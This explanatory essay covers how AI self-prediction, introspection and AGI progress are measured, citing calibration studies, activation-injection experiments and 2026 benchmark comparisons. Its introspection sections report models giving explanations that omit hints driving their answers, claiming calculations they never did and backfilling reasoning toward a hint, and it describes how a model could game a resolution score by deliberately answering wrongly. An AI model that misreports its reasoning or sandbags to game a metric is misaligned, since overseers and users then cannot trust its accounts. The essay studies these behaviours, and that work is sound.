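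Later studies still find overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen only to 65%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. That can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were also overconfident before any work had begun and when judging work by other companies' models.

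*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that confidence at each step should equal the chance that the whole task will succeed. A task may have many good routes, so it often makes no sense to ask whether one step was correct. The paper also warns against pooling all the steps into one score. Suppose easy tasks take 10 steps and hard ones take 100. An agent whose confidence falls with every step would get a good pooled AUROC even if it couldn't predict whether it would succeed.

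### Self-prediction as a proxy for intelligence

A machine that always replies "I don't know" has no resolution, because its confidence is the same for every question. Testers have to report resolution separately, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has perfect calibration and a perfect Brier score. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI also describes the reverse case, a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of 100%.

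A model can also inflate its resolution by deliberately giving wrong answers. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 questions right but can't tell which answers are right. If it replaces 40 answers at random with nonsense and states 0% confidence for those and 90% for the rest, its AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.93. Testers who report accuracy as well as AUROC would notice, because accuracy falls to 54%.

A pocket calculator is a harder case because its score involves no cheating. Suppose it answers every sum correctly with 100% confidence and gives an error message with 0% confidence for everything else. On any test that mixes sums with other questions, it predicts its own success perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it isn't intelligent.

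Self-prediction scores also depend heavily on the questions. Almost any model would get a high AUROC on a test that mixes simple sums with next week's lottery numbers, but a much lower one on a test whose questions are all equally difficult. Calibration varies as much between tests. On GSM8K, o1 stated 100% confidence and had a calibration error of 4, while on Humanity's Last Exam it stated 93% confidence and had an error of 83.

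Developers can also train self-prediction separately from problem-solving. Rescaling confidence scores improves calibration without changing the model. Improving resolution takes more work, but Kadavath and colleagues raised AUROC on story completion from 0.61 to 0.85 by training self-prediction on more subjects. The model predicted how often its original version had answered correctly, so the gain didn't come from completing more stories correctly.

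Self-prediction is a good proxy for intelligence only if more capable models are reliably better at it, and Barkan and colleagues mostly didn't find that they were. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but not the best Brier score, even though high accuracy makes a good Brier score easier to get. This fits the low correlation that Ren and colleagues found between calibration error and accuracy.

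A low correlation between self-prediction and accuracy makes self-prediction a weaker proxy for intelligence but more useful for choosing a model, because it adds information that accuracy doesn't provide. Testers could compare models more fairly by giving each one a set of tasks it can do about half of, as in the contract experiment. A weak model could then score as well as a strong one, as it should on a test of self-knowledge.

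## Introspection and accurate self-explanation

Self-understanding includes both predicting what one can do and accurately explaining how one does it. A model may correctly predict that it will solve a problem and then give a false account of how it did so. Explanations are much harder to score than answers because testers usually have no answer key for how the model reached its answer.

### Learned facts, self-prediction and introspection

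If GPT-4o writes "I am GPT-4o, made by OpenAI", the statement is correct, but probably only because its developers put that fact in its training text or instructions. People likewise know their date of birth because someone told them. A model may also predict its own behaviour, for example that it will back down when a user disputes a correct answer. It could do so accurately using only general information about how AI models tend to behave.

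An introspective report accurately describes an internal state and depends on that state itself, not only on outside evidence. Hungry people can feel their hunger, while a friend has to guess from their face or from how long ago they ate. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access.

To test for privileged access, researchers compare a system's report on itself with an outsider's report based on the same evidence. If the outsider does equally well, the system's report isn't evidence of introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that fails this test. A model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choice is. But a different model that saw the same text could identify the temperature just as accurately.

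### Models predicting themselves and each other

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they hadn't given yet, such as whether the next number they would give in the sequence 1, 4, 6 would be even or odd. The researchers then had the models continue the sequence and checked their predictions. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

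The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training but gave it no facts about the change, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

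The skill was narrow. Models couldn't predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then read off the property. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether their answer to 17 + 6 would be odd adds the numbers, gets 23, and sees that it is odd. This requires their own arithmetic, but they don't have to observe themselves thinking. This would also explain the failure with stories, which are too long to work out in advance.

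Another explanation for Llama's advantage is that Llama resembles itself more than GPT-4o resembles it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for resemblance in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one that differed only in the random numbers it started training with. If the models could introspect, their judgements should have matched their own probabilities better.

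The models mostly got the grammar right under both methods, so they understood the question. But the methods agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models apparently use somewhat different knowledge to write sentences than to judge them.

Predictions about grammar matter less to most users than predictions about bad behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine tests on 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests covered behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. To test giving in, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushed back, and asked the model to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, and predicted the same for a capable AI assistant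 in general.

The table shows how well various predictions tracked a model's measured behaviour, averaged over models and tests.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
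| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Other models' behaviour is therefore a better guide to how a model will behave than the model's own answers. The last two rows benefit from averaging over several models, which removes noise. But even without that benefit, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted another model's. The frontier models were better than the small ones at predicting how AI assistants generally behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

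Two tests of AI agents are a partial exception. Models differ most from one another on these tests, and there is most for a model to know about itself. Questions about the model itself gave correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for questions about AI agents in general. But other models' answers about themselves did about as well as the model's own, so this isn't good evidence of privileged access either.

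The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower their predictions of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

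The result is similar when models predict their own reasoning. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), models tried to predict which considerations would drive a forecast. They were only about one percentage point more accurate about their own forecasts than about another model's.

### Planting a concept in a model's activations

A more direct approach is to change something inside a model and test whether it reports the change. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average activations for other words. The difference represents bread. He then added it to the activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected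 an "injected thought". The text never mentioned bread, so someone who saw only the text couldn't have known about the injection.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four conditions:

- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report would change if the internal state changed. A model that calls itself a language model only because it learned to do so in training fails this condition.
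- *Internality*: the model doesn't work out its state by reading what it has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it. An urge to write "bread" isn't enough.

He didn't demonstrate the fourth condition directly. His indirect evidence is that the question called for a yes or no, and an urge to write "bread" wouldn't by itself make a model answer yes.

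At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and did so before writing the word. In one of the failed trials, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting any thought, but added that the ocean remained calm. The standard Claude models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, and injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

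*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected injections up to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model could observe the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. It seems to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed the concept.

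Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one of the better settings, the model also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question, so the injections weren't simply making the model agree with everything.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models specifically detect injections into their activations or react to anything unusual. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt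 from an injection.

This weakens the claim that models can tell when someone has tampered with their activations. It does less damage to the claim that they notice their own states, because a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal state. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could observe its own state without knowing what caused it. But they point out that a simple rule, which nobody would call self-aware, could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers got too large.

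Injections may also be unusually easy to detect. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. But a simple program trained to read the activations could identify the sentence 37% of the time in an untrained network. An injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network can inspect itself.

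How often a model detects an injected thought also depends on what developers have trained it to say about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that one group of internal features responds to the injected thought and suppresses another group that otherwise makes the model answer no. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, removing a pattern associated with refusing requests raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. So a model that denies having an injected thought may still contain information that it has one.

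Models don't detect everything that affects their behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed what models did. The models reported it barely more often than comparable control injections, although the researchers could train a model to name the state without error.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that some models can report, though unreliably, that something has disturbed their activations. They are weak evidence that a model can report why it gave an ordinary answer, which is what users usually want to know.

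### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's explanation with what researchers could see of its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

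When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. The tracing showed that Claude had used a different method. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them. It learned to explain them from text in which people describe the school method, but that text couldn't show it how to add in its head.

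Claude may have taken the question to mean "How does one add these numbers?" and given a good answer to that. This explanation is harder to believe in the case where Claude, asked for the cosine of a large number, claimed to have done a calculation and the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards, inventing steps that led to the hinted answer. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the model.

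The tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce errors. A calculation that seems to be missing could in principle be in the part it doesn't capture.

### Hints that change the answer

Testers can check a model's explanation of its answer without looking inside the model if they control one of the causes of that answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the testers read the model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

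*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out of their reasoning what had driven their answers. The models mentioned some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

The rate depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a model writes, "The note says C, but I'll check for myself", and then argues for C. A keyword search would count this as honest, but under the instructions to the AI judges in *Lie to Me* (2026) it would be unfaithful, because the model doesn't present the hint as a reason for its answer.

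Hint tests are also narrow, since each has a single cause that the testers already know. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in more natural conversations and then searched for its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with inputs called "max" and "min". It got the range of the function's results wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

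A good self-explanation should let a reader predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including hint tests they hadn't trained on. Training on hint tests seems to transfer less well to other questions. The researchers cite an earlier method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

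Self-explanations can be useful even when they are incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models' predictions of a model's behaviour were about 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate after they read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

### People who misreport their reasons

People also give false reasons without knowing it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

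Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own judgements were often close to the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences a choice. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that language models' reports about themselves mostly reflect general beliefs about AI.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing details that appeared only in the wrong photograph. One man said he liked earrings, but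 the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Lindsey produced something similar in Claude. He inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but accepted it as intentional if he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in its activations before that point. Claude did better than the people in one respect, since it normally rejected the word unless its activations were altered.

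These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about themselves. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so any reason people gave for preferring one was bound to be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about what they are feeling, planning or paying attention to. They doubted mainly that people can observe the processes behind their judgements. Someone who does long division on paper can also report the steps accurately.

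### Intelligence without accurate self-report

The people who misreported why they liked something were ordinary, intelligent adults, so accurate self-report isn't necessary for intelligence. Claude likewise got the right answer, 95, even though it gave a false account of how it did the addition.

Accurate self-report isn't sufficient for intelligence. A printer's low-ink warning accurately reports an internal state that people can't see from outside. The warning depends on the ink level, but nobody thinks the printer is intelligent.

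Introspection might still help a model learn faster by letting it identify the faulty step in its own reasoning, just as a chess player who remembers which line of thought led to a blunder can avoid repeating it. If so, more capable models should tend to be better at introspection, but the evidence is mixed. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best at detecting injections, but capability poorly predicted how the others ranked. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, frontier models showed no more self-knowledge than small ones.

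A stronger argument is that trust requires accurate self-report. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, when the applicant's postcode actually decided it. The applicant may spend a year trying to earn more without improving their chances, and the bank won't discover that its model discriminates by neighbourhood. This can happen even if the model's decisions are accurate on average, because people act on the explanation as well as the decision.

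Trust doesn't always require an explanation, though. A mathematician can rely on a computer-checked proof without knowing how the model found it. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without understanding how they worked, because they could see the results. A good record is enough when the next case resembles the earlier ones and someone can check the outcome. Self-reports would be most valuable in untested situations, such as a long task where a model has access to a company's accounts. But if models' reports about tested situations are inaccurate and flattering, there is little reason to rely on them in untested ones.

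### What testers can compare a report with

To score a model's self-report, testers need another way to find out whether it is true. The table lists the main methods.

| What the model reports on | How testers find out the truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its future behaviour | Run the model and count | An outsider may predict it just as well |
| A concept in its activations | Plant the concept themselves | The model may notice only that something is odd |
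| Whether a hint decided its answer | Remove the hint and ask again | It covers only one cause, which testers already know |
| Whether changing the prompt would change its answer | Change the prompt and run it many times | It shows what mattered in the prompt, not what happened inside |
| The steps of its computation | Trace them | The trace is partial and takes hours |

Testers can also plant a reason for a decision in a model, instead of a concept. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The researchers therefore knew how much each feature should matter, and the models' descriptions of the weights were accurate. But the models may have learned the weights as facts about themselves during training, as GPT-4o learned its name, rather than detecting them while making decisions.

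*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it. Suppose two models refuse a request and both correctly explain that it involved a dangerous dose of a medicine. The first model's explanation draws on the computation that caused its refusal, while the second model's is a good guess about why an AI would refuse. In principle, disabling the computation that caused the refusal would change both the refusal and the explanation in the first model, but only the refusal in the second.

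This requires tools that can find the right computation, and current tools are limited. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading another model's activations and asked it to predict how changes to a prompt would affect that model's behaviour. The agent did no better than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

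Even with better tools, testers would still have to decide how detailed an explanation must be to count as accurate. A model performs billions of calculations for each word, so any explanation a person can read leaves out nearly all of them. If Claude had answered that it estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, most people would probably accept that as accurate, although it doesn't explain how Claude did either.

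## How the definition changes conclusions about progress

Keeping the models fixed and changing only the measure shows how much of a conclusion about AI progress comes from the measure.

### One zero among ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% counts as AGI. Each total is the unweighted average of ten domain scores, expressed as percentages of full marks.

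| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |

A plain average lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system shouldn't count as general if it fails completely at something essential. He proposes a family of averages that testers can make stricter:

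M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and a lower p gives weak domains more influence on the result. When p is 1, this is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which weak domains pull down even further. For a system with just two scores, 90 and 10, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

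GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the geometric mean of its ten domain scores is zero, whatever it scored in the other nine. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero. This measure therefore shows no progress between the two models, although GPT-5 scored higher in seven of the ten domains.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 because his calculation replaces a score of zero with a tiny positive number, about a millionth of full marks. This replacement value is arbitrary but greatly affects the result, which would be about 8 with a billionth and about 39 with 1%.

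Fourati's preferred measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. It is much less sensitive to the arbitrary number, since replacing that number with a true zero would lower GPT-5's score only to about 22. He argues that 24 is more realistic than 57 because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. GPT-6 Astra later scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that it would score about 95 on Fourati's measure.

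Testers can also change the weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that equal weighting is itself a strong claim that every domain matters equally. He thinks it gives too much credit to, for example, a fast system that can't retain anything. But his sample weights, based partly on human test data, give long-term memory storage 7% instead of 10%, which raises GPT-5's score.

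| How the ten scores are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27 | 57 |
| Reynolds's sample weights | 30 | 64 |
| Fourati's average over many levels of strictness | 7 | 24 |
| Geometric mean, with a true zero | 0 | 0 |

Strict averages also make progress look sudden. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its plain average would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54. The same improvement would look like a breakthrough or a minor gain, depending on the average used.

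None of these methods puts GPT-4 ahead, and no other choice of weights could, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

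*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accepted Huang's claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected it, saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed instead to a test he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which a system would have to complete at least eight of ten tasks. Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts, noting that he had helped write the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues and arguing that some of the ten tasks look closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

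Marcus could have rejected the claim using the earlier definition. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the model as accepting text and images and producing only text. A system that can't process sound can't reach the 100% that the definition requires. Testers could avoid this problem by testing ChatGPT as a whole, including any other models it uses for speech, but they would then be scoring a product instead of a model.

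The AGI Society makes a similar distinction about mathematics. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The proof is impressive evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do.

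The size of Astra's advance over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the benchmark. The table compares the two models using results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
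| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra would seem revolutionary to someone who cared only about ARC-AGI-3, but the LifeSciBench results alone would give no reason to switch to it. Its small gain on GPQA Diamond is less informative because Sol had already answered nearly every question correctly.

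The last column does not show that Astra is strongest at mathematics and weakest at professional work, because each percentage depends on how hard the benchmark's makers chose to make it. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench was the best result of any model listed, ahead of 31.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools was higher but behind three Anthropic models, which scored 64–65%. Neither percentage shows how Astra compares with a person, because OpenAI's table has no human scores.

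### Two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 does have human results for comparison, but Astra's score on it depends on the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two set-ups:

- In the *standard* set-up, every company's model gets the same simple interface. The model can keep notes from one turn to the next, but it has to decide what to write down.
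- The *provider adapter* uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations to make them fit.

The model and the games are the same in both. The scores below are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
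| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that news reports usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the set-ups differ by at least 36 points. Higher effort makes a big difference in the standard set-up but hardly any with the adapter, which suggests that much of Astra's difficulty in the standard set-up is in keeping track of what it has worked out.

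ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. That set-up is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same help. The adapter is better for comparing Astra with people, since the human players didn't forget their reasoning after each move. OpenAI says the adapter is also closer to how customers use the model.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. It still doesn't call Astra AGI. It said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear goals. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information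 Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, also said that the games test only one part of intelligence.

People still cost less. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The run included at most the benchmark's 110 private games, so it cost at least $171 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

OpenAI's comparison with Sol may also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI mentions the special set-up only for Astra, in a footnote. If Sol's 7.8% came from the standard set-up, the like-for-like gain is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

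GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's review. There was almost no room left for improvement in the adapted set-up, while the score in the standard one rose nearly eight points in about ten weeks.

Even "learning" can mean more than one thing. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out a new game while playing it, while EBR-bench tests whether a model gets better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. In July 2026, before Astra came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models improved with repeated play.

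### Two indices, one release

Astra was an advance according to one leading capability index but not according to another, even though such indices are meant to smooth out differences between benchmarks by combining many of them.

| Model | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (v4.1.1) | Epoch Capabilities Index (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 166 |
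| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 164 |

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra level with its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on the index run by the research group Epoch AI. The two scales are different, so only the order of the models can be compared between them.

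The disagreement comes largely from what each index includes. Version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index combined nine tests, in areas such as office work, customer support, coding, science and factual recall. Astra improved on some and got worse on others:

- It gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam and did much better on AA-Omniscience, the test of recall and hallucination.
- It lost 2–3 points on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.
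- It lost about 80 points on GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. The points are Elo ratings, which come from comparing two pieces of work at a time. A gap of 80 means that Sol's work would win about 61% of comparisons with Astra's.

The nine tests did not include ARC-AGI-3 or any test devoted to mathematics. The Epoch index combines a different and larger set of benchmarks, and Astra's record came mainly from mathematics. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index, also a record, and 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

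GDPval-AA is the part of the Intelligence Index closest to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. Astra, the model that Brockman associated with AGI, did worse on that test than the model it replaced. But it gained about 80 points on AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test of office work, which the index didn't include. If Artificial Analysis had used AA-Briefcase in the index instead of GDPval-AA, it would probably have reported an improvement.

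In November, Epoch began to publish the probability that one model is more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. This figure accounts for uncertainty in the scores, but not for the possibility that the index includes the wrong benchmarks. Artificial Analysis could have been just as confident that Fable 5.1 is more capable than Astra.

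Scores from different versions of an index can't be compared either. Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index in September, but about 57 on version 5, which replaced it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on version 5, which puts it at about 62. Comparing that with the earlier 61 would make it look as if OpenAI had barely improved.

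By then, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two on both indices. However, Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents showed no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Measuring progress by price leads to a different conclusion. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol for the same score on the Intelligence Index, so customers who needed only that level of performance were better off with the old model. In November, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, which made it the bigger advance for those customers.

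### How often a model has to succeed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on each task, mostly in software, and records whether the model succeeds. It then fits a curve like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

- **t** is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- **h** is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.
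- **β** (beta) is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It equals h ÷ 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a flat curve can therefore have a long 50% horizon and a short 80% one.

METR's first estimates for two models from late 2025 rank them in opposite orders:

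| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

The two curves cross at tasks of about 46 minutes, where each model succeeds about three times in four. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the better choice for anyone who needs a higher success rate. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the true order could be different. METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

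A 50% success rate is fine when the work is easy to check. A programmer with good automated tests can run the model several times and keep a version that passes. The same rate is useless to a bookkeeper whose mistakes come to light only in an audit. In November 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, but that doesn't mean anyone could give those models a day's work and rely on the result without checking it.

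Epoch AI tested models on something closer to ordinary employment by giving them some of its own work. In October 2026, six models each tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They had roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, but badly on open-ended ones, such as designing an informative experiment.

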